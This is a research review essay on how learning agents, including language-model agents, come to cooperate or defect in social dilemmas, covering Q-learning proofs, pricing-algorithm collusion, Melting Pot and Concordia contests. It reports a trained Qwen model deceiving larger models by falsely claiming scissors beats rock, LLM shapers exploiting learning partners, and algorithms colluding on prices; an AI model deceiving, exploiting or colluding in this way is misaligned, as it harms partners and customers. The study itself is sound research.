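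The third game, Trust-and-Split, added conversation. In each round, each agent privately receives rock, paper or scissors. The agent with the winning hand values each of ten coins at 10, and the other values each at 1. They exchange messages and then say how many coins they want. If both ask for all ten, they get five each, worth 50 to one and 5 to the other, an average of 27.5. If the agent with the losing hand asks for none, the other gets 100, and the average is 50. The losing agent gives up 5 to provide a benefit of 50. This is a donation game in which the donor is chosen at random each round and the agents have to trust each other about who it is.

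Every model family ended up playing greedily in all three games. In the prisoner's dilemma, all the models initially earned more than the payoff for mutual defection, but their payoffs gradually fell to that level, so training removed whatever cooperative habit they started with. In the item-splitting game, agents learnt to ask for as much as possible of everything, including items they valued less than their partner did. In Trust-and-Split, they told the truth about their hands but then demanded all the coins.

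Larger models that had not trained on the game were easy to exploit. Piche and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model against a fixed copy of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, which has about 120 billion parameters. After roughly 50 training steps, the smaller model began to exploit the larger one at Trust-and-Split. It sometimes claimed that scissors beat rock and that it should therefore have the coins, and GPT-OSS-120B accepted this. The larger model was running at low reasoning effort, and in the published example it reasoned about arithmetic but not about whether its partner might be lying. GPT-5 nano was deceived in a similar way, though the researchers could afford only one run with it.

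Piche and colleagues then trained Qwen agents with Advantage Alignment, which rewards an agent for helping its partner when play has been going well for the agent and for hurting its partner when it has not. In the prisoner's dilemma, these agents earned 2.96 per round out of a possible 3. Agents trained without Advantage Alignment earned 1.0, the payoff for constant defection. In the item-splitting game, the Advantage Alignment agents earned 109.8, about 86 per cent of the maximum, compared with 82.5 for two agents that always asked for everything. In Trust-and-Split, they earned 41.6, compared with 27.5 for greedy agents and 49.9 for agents trained on the sum of both players' rewards.

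The agents trained on the sum cooperated best with each other, but against a greedy agent they got 17.5 while it got 50.6. The Advantage Alignment agents got 26.2 against the greedy agent, which got 30.0. The Advantage Alignment agents also took some advantage of unconditional cooperators, earning 134 to the cooperators' 102.7 in the item-splitting game. When the researchers froze an Advantage Alignment agent and trained a naive learner against it, the learner could not exploit it and learnt to cooperate.

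In half of the training games, the Advantage Alignment agents faced earlier versions of themselves. Without these older opponents, agents in the item-splitting game returned to greedy play. Agents that faced older opponents but lacked the added term also became greedy, so the older opponents were not enough on their own. Varied partners were enough for Weis and colleagues' ordinary learners, but those partners played randomly drawn strategies, which probably differed from each other much more than earlier versions of one agent do.

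The method is not yet reliable. In both splitting games, two of the eight training runs ended in greedy play, and one run of the prisoner's dilemma was unstable. Piche and colleagues also tested a model from a second family, Olmo 3 7B, in Trust-and-Split without adjusting the settings for it, and all three runs broke down into malformed text. Each agent's training update also requires the other agent's rewards, which competing companies would be unlikely to share. All the games had only two players.

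Nobody has to train a model on selfish rewards, as supporters of the inherited view could reply, but the experiment used a standard training method applied to each agent's own goal. Piche and colleagues point out that developers could produce greedy agents unintentionally, just by improving each agent at its own task. The experiment leaves open whether much larger models, or models trained on many other tasks at the same time, would lose the habit of cooperating as easily.

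### Changing behaviour without retraining

Instructions are the simplest alternative to retraining, and they work best in simple games. Piche and colleagues told untrained models to play tit-for-tat and explained what cooperating and defecting meant in each game. The models behaved roughly as instructed in the prisoner's dilemma but did not cooperate robustly in the two splitting games.

Messages between agents can greatly increase cooperation when the agents' interests already agree. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, Madmoun and Lahlou (2025) had four different models play a stag hunt, in which cooperating is the best reply if everyone else cooperates. Without communication, the models never cooperated. When each could send a single word first, cooperation rose to 96.7 per cent. The agents needed only some assurance that the others would cooperate, since none could gain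 by signalling cooperation and then defecting.

Messages had mixed effects in a public goods game with punishment, where agents could gain by breaking their word. With contributions multiplied by 1.6, messages raised the contribution rate from 48 to 71 per cent but lowered the average payoff from 184.4 to 127.5. Madmoun and Lahlou explain that agents who announced they would cooperate became targets for exploitation and punishment. With a multiplier of 4, messages raised contributions to 100 per cent and payoffs from 457.9 to 480. But when four players share the pool equally, a multiplier of 4 returns each player's full contribution, so the dilemma disappears.

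Madmoun and Lahlou also tried to teach cooperation through practice. Agents played a short prisoner's dilemma with two players, then one with four, then a three-round public goods game, before the ten-round game with punishment. After each stage, Claude Opus 4.1 wrote a strategic lesson from the record of play, which the researchers added to the agents' next prompt. This sequence reduced payoffs in the final game by 27.4 per cent compared with agents without practice.

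The lessons from the practice games lowered the agents' earnings. When neutral advice, such as considering the options carefully, replaced those lessons, agents that had played the same practice games earned 251.1, compared with 211.7 for agents without practice. Defection is the equilibrium of a three-round prisoner's dilemma, so the lessons were correct for the games they came from, but agents then applied them to a longer game where cooperation could have earned them more. One agent announced in the first round that it would defect pre-emptively, citing what it had learnt. Experience therefore changed these models' behaviour easily, through text alone, but in this case it taught them to stop cooperating.

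Gupta and colleagues let groups form their own norms. Their agents shared a fishery without a table of payoffs, so they had to discover the effects of their choices. They could punish each other at some loss to themselves, learn from more successful agents, and propose and vote on a rule for everyone. Groups whose agents could neither learn from each other nor vote lasted 16 rounds on average before the fish ran out or an agent starved, compared with 18 for groups with learning but not voting and 27 for groups with voting but not learning.

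Voting alone worked especially well in groups that started with selfish instructions, and these groups lasted 38 rounds. When agents in such a group can see who is doing best, they may copy whoever is overfishing most successfully. A vote gives everyone the same rule and does not favour the agent that is ahead. Gupta and colleagues also found that the norms depended more on which model the agents ran than on whether they started with altruistic or selfish instructions. Models from the same developer tended to resemble each other, which suggests that each developer's training affects its models in a distinctive way.

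### Whether an inherited habit counts as learnt

The question about learnt cooperation concerns agents that come to cooperate by trial and error while pursuing their own reward. A language model has learnt to cooperate only in the everyday sense that it acquired the habit through training. It first learns to predict what people wrote, and later tuning rewards it for answers its developers want, so it can acquire the habit without ever receiving a payoff from a donation game.

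Inheriting cooperation from human data resembles imitation, but imitators usually copy others who have done well, while a model trained to predict text learns from accounts of generosity whether or not it benefited the giver. Any trial and error behind the habit of cooperating was done by people, in situations that may be very different from the model's.

This also makes cooperation in a famous game hard to interpret. Gupta and colleagues warn that when a test states its payoffs openly, a model may retrieve an answer from its training text instead of working one out. A model trained on accounts of Axelrod's tournaments can play tit-for-tat without finding out whether it scores well. Li and Shirado did not tell their models that the public goods game would be repeated, partly for this reason.

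People also adopt norms from others before they have any experience of their own, and may later find that keeping promises benefits them. Similarly, an agent's inherited habit could become learnt in the stricter sense if its own rewards then supported it. In the experiments by Piche and colleagues, ordinary reward learning instead undermined cooperation, which survived only with Advantage Alignment. Small networks trained by that method reach a strategy close to tit-for-tat without any human text, so human text may have contributed little to cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. In Trust-and-Split, it provided the language the agents used to tell each other, truthfully or not, what they held.

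## Do learners reach cooperation, and do real incentives hold it in place?

Learners may fail to find a cooperative equilibrium even when one exists. They may also cooperate when doing so is not part of any equilibrium, because they wrongly estimate that defecting would not earn them more. A high rate of cooperation at the end of an experiment therefore shows what the agents learned to do, but not whether they would still cooperate if they knew what defecting would earn them.

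*Multiagent reinforcement learning in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Sandholm and Crites, 1996) reports early experiments in which several kinds of Q-learner played against tit-for-tat and against each other. All of them learnt to play optimally against tit-for-tat, a fixed strategy, but had difficulty against other learners, whose behaviour kept changing and who had no built-in policy for encouraging cooperation. Agents that remembered more past rounds, used tables instead of recurrent neural networks, and explored for longer did best. These results left open whether two Q-learners could reliably move from defection to cooperation.

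### From constant defection to win-stay, lose-shift

*Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bertrand, Duque and colleagues, 2025) proves that two Q-learners can reach cooperation under specified conditions. The agents remember one round and learn in self-play, with a single table of estimates controlling both players. The payoffs depend on a number g between 1 and 2. In the main example, g = 1.8, which gives a donation game with b = 1.8 and c = 0.2, plus 2 on every payoff. The figures below leave out the added 2 because it doesn't affect any choice. The discount factor is 0.6.

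Four long-run values explain the result:

| Course of play | Value to each player |
|---|---|
| Both always defect | 0 |
| Both alternate, starting with mutual defection | 1.5 |
| Both alternate, starting with mutual cooperation | 2.5 |
| Both always cooperate | 4 |

The agents begin by defecting in every situation, but their estimates must be optimistic. The estimate for cooperating must be between 0 and 1.5 after mutual defection, and between 1.5 and 4 after mutual cooperation. This second estimate must also exceed the estimate for defecting after mutual defection.

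Suppose that the learning rate is 0.1, the agents never explore, and they start with these estimates:

| Previous round | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Both defected | 1 | 2 |
| Both cooperated | 2.5 | 3 |

Both players defect and receive 0. Each round multiplies the estimate for defecting by 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.96, so after 17 rounds the estimate falls from 2 to just below 1. Cooperating now has the higher estimate. Because the players share a table, both switch to cooperating in the same round, and each receives 1.6.

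After this first mutual cooperation, the table's estimate for defecting is still higher than for cooperating, at 3 against 2.5. The agents therefore defect, cooperate again in the next round, and go on alternating. This strategy, which Bertrand and colleagues call lose-shift, is to cooperate after mutual defection and defect otherwise. Each defection after mutual cooperation earns 0, so the estimate for it falls from 3 to 2.77, 2.58 and then 2.42. The last value is below 2.5, so the agents stop defecting. They reach win-stay, lose-shift after 23 rounds, and the estimate for continuing to cooperate climbs towards 4.

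The sequence breaks down after mutual defection if an agent starts with a negative estimate for cooperating at that point. Constant defection lowers its estimate for defecting towards 0 but never below it, so the agent will defect for ever. The correct estimate for cooperating against a constant defector is −0.2, so an agent that started with accurate estimates would never stop defecting.

The alternating phase can also become permanent. While the agents alternate, the estimate for defecting after mutual cooperation falls only to 1.5. If the estimate for cooperating after mutual cooperation starts below 1.5, the agents keep alternating and cooperate in only half of the rounds. The upper limit of 4 ensures that the estimate for cooperating rises once cooperation begins. An estimate above 4 would fall instead, which could send the agents back to defecting.

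### What holds this cooperation in place

Once the agents have reached win-stay, lose-shift, real incentives support it. The strategy is stable in this game for any discount factor above 0.125, well below the 0.6 that Bertrand and colleagues used. At 0.6, defecting once is worth 3.24, compared with 4 for continuing to cooperate.

Agents that never explore have not discovered this. In the worked example, they put the value of defecting after mutual cooperation at 2.42 because whenever one agent tried it, the other defected in the same round. No agent ever defected alone, so none experienced retaliation. Their rule of defecting after a mismatch was left over from the starting table. The agents' choice is correct, but their estimate of 2.42 is too low.

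Bertrand and colleagues extended the theorem to agents that explore. If exploration and the learning rate α are both small enough, the agents reach a cooperative strategy with high probability, in a number of rounds proportional to 1/α. The proof bounds the effect of exploratory moves. A single update can change an estimate by at most α times the gap between the highest and lowest payoffs, divided by 1 − γ. In the example, this maximum is 0.5 at a learning rate of 0.1 and 0.05 at 0.01. If the learning rate is small, a few exploratory moves therefore cannot change the order of the estimates.

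The formal guarantee is weaker than it appears because "cooperative" here covers both win-stay, lose-shift and the alternating strategy. Alternation isn't an equilibrium, and exploration can send alternating agents back to constant defection before they try again. In Bertrand and colleagues' simulations, however, agents that explored little followed nearly the same path to win-stay, lose-shift as agents that didn't explore.

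Too much exploration prevented cooperation. When agents chose the action with the lower estimate 20 per cent of the time, none of the 100 runs at each learning rate ended in cooperation. Bertrand and colleagues attribute this to win-stay, lose-shift becoming unstable. But their stability condition puts the limit for this game nearer 25 per cent, so another cause is likely. An agent that often tries cooperating while its partner defects will lower its optimistic estimate for cooperating before it can act on that estimate.

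A designer can set starting values directly in a table, but not in a neural network. Bertrand and colleagues therefore first trained a network against a random player. In the g = 1.8 game, a random partner makes defecting worth 2.25 and cooperating worth 2.05 in every situation, so the agent learns to defect, but its value estimates are far above the 0 that two defectors get. This only approximates the theorem's conditions, but in five runs the networks then moved from defection to win-stay, lose-shift in self-play. Random play at the start of training may help other learners in the same way, such as Geng and colleagues' agents, which also began by exploring completely at random.

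The proof depends on self-play. Two separate learners with different estimates would usually stop defecting in different rounds. The one that cooperated first would receive −0.2 instead of 1.6, and might well go back to defecting. Copies that share a table avoid this because they switch to cooperation at the same time. Cooperation between separate learners therefore needs another explanation.

### How random variation helps learners leave defection

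Barfuss and Meylahn (2023), in *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation*, studied two separate learners with random starting estimates. Both used Expected SARSA, which is closely related to Q-learning but values the next situation by averaging over the agent's likely actions instead of taking the best one. Each agent received a reward of 1 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection. A lone defector received 1.5 or 1.25, depending on the version of the game.

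When learners had perfect information and adopted the best reply to each other's current strategy at every step, they reached win-stay, lose-shift from at most 1 in 64 starting points. When they took smaller steps, with learning and exploration rates below 0.1, learners with perfect information reached it from 40 to 50 per cent of starting points.

Ordinary learners estimate the value of each action from a limited sample of rounds, so luck affects their estimates. When Barfuss and Meylahn had agents learn from batches of 2,048 or 4,096 rounds, the share using win-stay, lose-shift rose above 80 per cent, and it came close to 100 per cent for many other settings. The shares using constant defection and permanent retaliation rose at first but later declined. Barfuss and Meylahn infer that lucky or unlucky samples push agents out of those two strategies more easily than out of win-stay, lose-shift.

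This may explain why the earlier learners struggled to cooperate with each other. Barfuss and Meylahn think Sandholm and Crites ran too few rounds with too little exploration to see much cooperation. Their own agents needed about a million rounds when they updated after every round, and about 100,000 when they learnt from batches. The batch learners also explored more and had a higher learning rate, so batching may not account for all the difference in speed.

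Geng and colleagues explain the effect of batch size mathematically. If each update averages B samples, the random part of the update shrinks in proportion to 1/√B. To isolate this effect, they used a one-round stag hunt in which mutual cooperation pays 4, mutual defection 1, a lone defector 2 and a lone cooperator 0. Both mutual cooperation and mutual defection are equilibria. When learners rarely explore and batches are large enough, the rates at which they leave each one are roughly:

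- leaving defection: e^(−B/(16α))
- leaving cooperation: e^(−4B/α)

The exponent for leaving cooperation is 64 times as large as the one for leaving defection, so learners leave defection much more readily and spend most of their time cooperating. Doubling the batch size squares both rates of leaving, which makes them far smaller. In simulations that started from defection, agents with smaller batches moved to cooperation sooner.

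Random variation doesn't favour cooperation in every game. If a lone defector in this stag hunt got 3.5 instead of 2, then by the same formulas learners would leave cooperation more readily than defection. The noise moves learners between equilibria, and the payoffs determine where they stay longest. In a one-round donation game, mutual defection is the only equilibrium, so there is no cooperative equilibrium for noise to move learners into.

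The same effect could also explain cooperation on sparse networks. Agents with fewer neighbours collect fewer samples between updates, so luck has more influence on what they learn. Geng and colleagues found that their agents stopped defecting sooner on such networks. Son and colleagues had suggested instead that extra neighbours weaken the link between an agent's current move and the behaviour it meets next. Both effects could occur together.

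### Cooperation that rests on a mistake

The strongest reason for doubt is that learners with no memory can appear to cooperate almost all the time, even though defecting always earns them more. They keep one estimate for cooperating and one for defecting, and they cannot respond to what a partner did. Since they cannot retaliate, defecting always earns c more, as in a single round.

Geng and colleagues analysed two memoryless Q-learners with equal starting estimates. If these are optimistic enough, the learners settle into a mostly cooperative pattern whenever

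ε < 1 − √(c/b).

In the running example, the limit is 1 − √(1/3), or about 0.42. The estimates for the two actions stay almost equal, and the agents repeatedly switch between the actions, so the pattern is not an equilibrium in the usual sense.

While both agents cooperate, each gets 2. Now and then an agent defects to explore, gets 3, and raises its estimate for defecting. Once this estimate overtakes the one for cooperating, both agents begin to defect. They get 0 and update the estimate for defecting in almost every round, so it quickly falls and they go back to cooperating. At ε = 0.01, about two thirds of an agent's defections bring 3 and the other third bring 0, so defecting brings an average of 2, about the same as cooperating.

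A third of the agent's defections happen while its partner is defecting, but few of its cooperative moves do, so the agent is comparing averages from different periods.

The formula that Geng and colleagues derived for this pattern implies the following cooperation rates in the running example:

| Exploration rate ε | Share of moves that are cooperative |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99% |
| 0.10 | 92% |
| 0.30 | 74% |
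| 0.40 | 60% |
| 0.45 | 22.5% |

At an exploration rate of 0.45, the false cooperation has disappeared, and the only cooperative moves left are those a constant defector makes while exploring. Geng and colleagues attribute the pattern to insufficient exploration, but the table shows that exploration can be insufficient even when a learner acts at random in 40 per cent of rounds.

The economists Banchio and Mantegazza studied memoryless learners in the game that Bertrand and colleagues later used. They attributed apparent collusion to coupling between the algorithms, meaning that each learner's estimates depend on what the other is doing at the time. In an idealised version that averages out chance, they found no equilibrium in which the estimate for cooperating was higher than the estimate for defecting. Constant defection was always an equilibrium, and in some settings there was also a point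 where the two estimates were equal. Bertrand and colleagues regard the partial cooperation at that point as an artefact of leaving out memory.

Their own agents can remember the previous round, so a partner can punish a defection. This makes their cooperation sounder, but the two cases would be hard to tell apart by watching ordinary play, because both can start from optimistic estimates and end in nearly constant cooperation.

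### Telling real cooperation from apparent cooperation

A researcher can make one agent defect once and watch what its partner does next. Suppose two agents have been cooperating in the running example, with γ = 0.9, and the agent made to defect then returns to its usual strategy. Continued cooperation would have been worth 20.

| How the pair plays | Partner's response | Value of the forced defection |
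|---|---|---|
| Win-stay, lose-shift | Defects once, then cooperates | 19.2 |
| Permanent retaliation | Defects for ever | 3 |
| No memory | Continues to cooperate | 21 |

Only in the last case does defecting pay. These agents are not cooperating out of fear of the response, since their partners don't respond.

Punishment can sustain cooperation only if it outweighs what the defector gained and the partner has a reason to carry it out, so observing punishment is not enough to show that cooperation will last. When two patient players use tit-for-tat, retaliation outweighs the gain from defecting, but the partner has no reason to retaliate, so learners would eventually stop punishing.

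The best test is therefore to freeze one agent's strategy and train a new learner against it for a long time, with plenty of exploration. The frozen partner gives the learner a fixed environment, so the learner's estimates can become accurate. If the learner learns to defect, the original agents were cooperating by mistake. If it learns to cooperate and to punish exploratory defections, real incentives support the whole strategy. Unless the agents are identical, the researcher should repeat the test with the roles reversed. Piche and colleagues ran part of this test when they trained a naive learner against a frozen Advantage Alignment agent and found that the learner came to cooperate.

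Simply raising the exploration rate while both agents keep learning would be a misleading test. In the running example, win-stay, lose-shift fails above an exploration rate of about 0.23, while false cooperation between memoryless learners can last until 0.42. At a rate of 0.3, the test could eliminate the real cooperation and leave the false cooperation.

### Algorithms that set prices

Markets provide a test outside these games. Two competing sellers face a social dilemma if both would profit from high prices but each could gain customers by undercutting the other. If both keep prices high, they are cooperating at their customers' expense, which competition authorities call collusion. Agreements to do this are illegal, but learning algorithms might reach the same prices without any agreement.

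Automated pricing was already common by 2015. Bertrand and colleagues cite an estimate that a third of Amazon's largest third-party sellers were using it by then. Some of this software follows fixed rules instead of learning, and it can also raise prices. The question here is whether learners arrive at high prices on their own and then punish sellers that undercut them.

In *Artificial intelligence, algorithmic pricing, and collusion* (2020), the economist Emilio Calvano and co-workers let Q-learners set prices in a simulated market, then forced a price cut to see whether the learners would punish it. Bertrand and colleagues, who include Calvano, summarise the result as high prices sustained by reward and punishment. This is much stronger evidence that incentives sustain cooperation than high prices alone, which memoryless learners could also produce by mistake.

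German petrol stations, which began to adopt machine-learning pricing tools after 2017, provide evidence from a real market. Assad and co-workers (2024) found that adoption raised profit margins only where multiple competitors used the tools. If the software had merely predicted demand better, a station should have profited from it even when its rivals set prices by hand. The pattern therefore suggests that margins rose because the algorithms responded to each other.

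The evidence doesn't show which kind of cooperation the stations reached. Retaliation between algorithms would raise margins only where competitors had also adopted them, but coupled mistakes could produce the same pattern. To separate these explanations, an investigator would need to know how rivals responded when one station cut its price for an unrelated reason, and whether the cut would have been profitable without that response.

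The answer affects what a regulator should expect. If high prices rest on mistaken estimates, a seller with a better algorithm will discover that it can gain by undercutting, and prices may fall without intervention. If retaliation supports high prices, that seller will learn that undercutting is unprofitable, so more accurate learning would help to keep prices high. Customers overpay in either case while high prices last.

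Barfuss and Meylahn argue that regulators should consider how long algorithms take to learn to collude, as well as whether they do. Their faster agents needed about 100,000 rounds. That would take more than 11 years if sellers changed prices once an hour, but about ten weeks if they changed them once a minute. Sellers could also train their algorithms in a simulated market first. The algorithms would then start out ready to cooperate with the rivals they had trained against, but might not be ready to cooperate with the rivals they met in the real market.

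## Does learnt cooperation survive strangers and exploiters?

Even cooperation that real incentives support can break down when an agent meets a partner it did not train with. Suppose one pair of agents in the running example has learnt win-stay, lose-shift and another pair has learnt permanent retaliation. Agents cooperate both within and across these pairs until, in a match between agents from different pairs, one defects by accident. The retaliator then defects in every later round. The win-stay, lose-shift agent alternates between cooperating and defecting, because it cooperates whenever both agents made the same move in the previous round. It averages −0.5 per round, while the retaliator averages 1.5. If it had been playing a copy of itself, both would have been cooperating again two rounds after the accident.

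Self-play hides such mismatches because both players follow the same rule, which may be an arbitrary convention that only copies share. It also hides how easily others can exploit an agent that always cooperates. Piche and colleagues' models trained on joint reward had this weakness.

*Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) warns that researchers who never test agents with unfamiliar partners may mistake overfitting for progress, because agents can get better at responding to one another in ways that may be useless elsewhere. According to Du and colleagues, an agent among strangers has to work out whom to trust, reciprocate with like-minded partners, resist exploitation and adapt to new conventions. One approach is to prepare a response to each of several types of partner, then classify a stranger by its past moves, but this works only if training covered enough types.

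### Deciding that a stranger has defected

Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, designed an agent that meets an unknown partner only once, in a game with many steps. They took their requirements from tit-for-tat. The agent should begin by cooperating, respond to defection so that others cannot exploit it, forgive so that cooperation can resume, and use a strategy that is simple for a partner to understand.

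In a simulated world no single move counts as defection, so the agent judges a partner by how much the partner gains. Before it meets anyone, it learns two policies in self-play. Training on the sum of both players' rewards produces a cooperative policy, and training on each player's own reward produces a selfish one. The agent starts with the cooperative policy and checks whether its partner does what that policy would recommend. If the partner chooses another action a in situation s, the agent estimates the partner's gain:

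D = Q(s, a) − Q(s, a_C)

Here a_C is the recommended action, and Q is the partner's expected reward if both players cooperate from then on. The agent estimates D by simulating the rest of the game many times, starting half the simulations with a and half with a_C.

The agent keeps a running total of these gains. When the total passes a threshold, it switches to the selfish policy for k steps, where k is the smallest number that makes the partner lose more than α times what it gained. It then cooperates again. In the running example, a partner that defects against a cooperator gets 3 instead of 2, so D is 1. The partner loses 2 in each round of mutual defection, so one round of punishment is enough when α = 1.5.

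Judging by gains means that a partner can take a different route to its own coins without provoking punishment. Lerer and Peysakhovich compared their agent with one that switched to the selfish policy for ever after any unexpected action. In the Coin Game, the strategies performed as follows:

| Strategy | Reward with a copy | Reward against a selfish partner, relative to a selfish agent | Partner's gain from cooperating instead of being selfish |
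|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperative | 68 | −58 | −41 |
| Always selfish | 2 | 0 | −58 |
| Punishes gains, then forgives | 63 | −16 | 33 |
| Punishes any unexpected action for ever | 2 | 0 | −59 |

The last strategy did no better than selfish play, even when paired with a copy of itself, because it treated harmless differences as defection. The results were similar in a version of the video game Pong where a player who scores gains 1 and the opponent loses 2, although the partner's gain from cooperating was only 2.5.

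Lerer and Peysakhovich also froze their agent and trained a selfish learner against it in the Coin Game. The learner came to cooperate, whereas a learner trained against a partner that always cooperated learnt to exploit it. They could not repeat this test in Pong because training was unstable.

Each time the agent returns to cooperation, a constant defector can exploit it again, though raising α after each punishment would make this rarer. The method also assumes two players and only one way to divide the gains from cooperation. If several divisions are possible, two strangers might both want to cooperate but disagree about which division to use.

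Another early paper, *Learning through probing* (Anastassacos and Musolesi, 2018), reported agents that cooperated with each other and also did well against fixed strategies from Axelrod's tournaments. Fixed strategies are fairly easy opponents, however, because they never adapt to exploit the agent.

### Melting Pot

*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) introduced a much-needed common test for larger groups, a suite of about 85 scenarios. Researchers first train a population of agents in a simulated world, then put some of them in the same world with bots they have never met. Because the agents already know the world, the test mainly measures how they cope with unfamiliar bots.

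According to *Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024), designers build the bots by combining simple scripts with behaviours learnt through reinforcement learning. The training rewards particular events, including events that the contestants' agents cannot observe. One bot cleans the river in Cleanup only while other players are cleaning. Others cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma until a partner has defected one, two or three times, then defect permanently. In some scenarios the trained agents outnumber the bots and have to keep cooperation going despite them, while in others the trained agents are the minority and have to fit in with the bots.

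The 2023 contest used four worlds with between 7 and 16 players. A team's score was the average reward of its own agents, scaled so that 0 was the worst score among earlier baselines and 1 was the best. *Beyond the high score* (2025) notes that entries could also fall below 0. In the final, 8 of 23 teams scored above 1 across 51 held-out scenarios, some of which included trained agents. But the teams had already received scores on 12 of these scenarios and could adjust their agents in response.

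The winning team used no learning. It wrote separate rules for each world, including ways for its agents to recognise one another. In Territory, where players claim walls and can eliminate each other, its agents opened with a fixed sequence of turns and shots. They treated any neighbour that did not do the same as an outsider they could attack and take walls from. Another team planned for its agents to recognise one another in a berry-planting world by turning an unpopular colour, but it confused red with blue and noticed only on the last day.

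These teams had deliberately built private conventions, and the scoring rewarded them for it. Only the rewards of a team's own agents counted, so harming strangers carried no penalty. Trivedi and colleagues found that high-scoring teams often left the bots with low rewards, especially when the teams' agents followed hand-written rules. In one episode, two agents from the same team killed the only stranger and then shared the territory. In Cleanup, agents got reciprocating bots to start cleaning, then left to eat apples.

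The top two teams also did very well in some worlds and badly in others. Trivedi and colleagues concluded that future contests should rank teams separately in each world and measure how their agents affect the strangers. The 2023 result shows that some trained agents earned more among strangers than earlier ones had, but a high score did not prove that an agent had cooperated.

### The Concordia contest

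The successor contest tested language model agents. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) covers the entries that 25 teams submitted in late 2024. Every agent ran on the same model, Google's Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters. The teams wrote only the program around the model, including its memory and the questions it had to consider before acting. The contest therefore tested inherited cooperation, aided by a designer, more than cooperation learnt from reward.

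The agents faced five kinds of situation, described in text. Friends chose a pub, merchants haggled, workers decided whether to strike, two villages negotiated an alliance against raiders, and contestants on a reality show played games such as the prisoner's dilemma. A game master, also running on a language model, decided what happened after each action.

The organisers designed the unfamiliar partners to resemble human types, such as naive altruists, stubborn characters and conditional cooperators. They held back 14 scenarios for the final evaluation and included some partners that offered no opportunity to cooperate. Smith and colleagues rescaled each score so that 0 was the lowest possible in that scenario and 1 the highest. The average rescaled score was 0.426. They also ranked the agents by Elo, the rating system used in chess.

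Most entries did no better than a simple baseline called the rational agent, and some did significantly worse. Only five were significantly better. The baseline then joined the five highest-rated entries in a final where they all played each other:

| Agent | Elo rating with the organisers' characters | Elo rating in the final |
|---|---|---|
| Winner of the final | 1564 | 1561 |
| Rational agent baseline | 1477 | 1459 |
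| Leader before the final | 1588 | 1433 |

The early leader finished last of the six, below the baseline. Elo ratings can be unreliable when agents perform similarly, but three other ranking methods gave the same top three in the final. Doing well with characters the organisers wrote was apparently a poor predictor of doing well with other teams' agents.

Scores fell by 10 to 20 percentage points when a scenario required persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour. The lowest-scoring agents were particularly weak at discouraging antisocial behaviour, a skill close to the ability to respond to defection that Lerer and Peysakhovich require of an agent. Many agents also lost track of their goals or failed to follow the strategy in their own code.

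Smith and colleagues caution that overfitting may explain the poor results better than any limit on what language models can do, because several teams had scored much higher on the practice scenarios. Much stronger models have since appeared.

### Steering a partner that learns

A stranger can also do harm by changing what an agent learns. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, tested this with a method that builds on M-FOS, using two copies of a small language model, Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters. One copy was a naive learner that updated after every 20-round game. The other, the shaper, updated only after five successive games with its partner, and its prompt included a running count of each outcome.

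After training, the agents earned these average rewards per round:

| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Shaper's partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Matching pennies | about 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Prisoner's dilemma with a changed reward for the shaper | 1.00 each | 5.88 | 2.86 |

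In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, the shaper first cut its own cooperation sharply, then held it steady for a while to keep its partner cooperating, and finally reduced it further. The partner ended up with less than the 1 it would have got under mutual defection. Partners that began by cooperating only about a quarter of the time did little better. Yet the pair's total reward rose from 2.00 to 4.06, so measuring only the total would have made this exploitation look like an improvement.

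Whether steering helps or harms the partner depends first on which outcome is best for the shaper. In the stag hunt, both players earn most when they hunt the stag together, so the shaper gains by steering its partner towards the stag. Two naive learners usually ended up hunting hare. In the prisoner's dilemma, the shaper earns most when it defects while its partner cooperates. In matching pennies, the shaper can gain only at its partner's expense.

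Garcia Segura and colleagues could get mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma only by making it the shaper's best outcome. Rewarding the shaper with the sum of both payoffs would not have been enough. In the running example, such a shaper would cooperate even with a defector, because cooperating gives a total of 2 and defecting gives 0. Its partner would then defect and take 3 instead of 2.

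Meulemans and colleagues found that when both agents can steer their partner, they may push each other from extortion into cooperation. An agent could also defend itself more simply, by defecting whenever it has been earning less than it would under mutual defection. This rule would have protected the naive learner here, but it would not stop an extortioner that leaves its partner slightly better off than mutual defection would.

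### Evidence that could settle the matter

Better evidence would start with agents from separate research groups, trained by different methods and with no shared signals. If they earned nearly as much with each other as with their own copies, their cooperation would not depend on a private convention. The researchers would need to report both sides' rewards, since Melting Pot's entrants could score well while leaving the strangers worse off. Concordia's final came close to such a test, but all its agents ran on one small model.

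Most of the evidence on resisting exploiters comes from two-player games. In a larger group, an agent that stops contributing to punish one defector also hurts everyone else. Cooperation may also already be near the limit on group size that Geng and colleagues calculated. Researchers would therefore have to repeat the tests with more players and different numbers of exploiters.

Rare accidents add up over a long deployment. Suppose each round carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a mistake that ends a pair's cooperation for good. About 99 per cent of pairs would still be cooperating after 100 rounds, but almost none would be after 100,000. A short test could not distinguish these agents from ones that recover from such mistakes.

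The hardest test is against opponents that keep learning. Training new learners against a frozen agent can reveal exploiters as well as mistaken cooperation. In the running example, a learner that averaged more than the 2 per round earned by steady cooperation would have found a weakness. Researchers would then have to let the agent keep learning too, because an agent that nobody can exploit while it is frozen may become exploitable as it learns.

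## How much of learnt cooperation is the designer's work?

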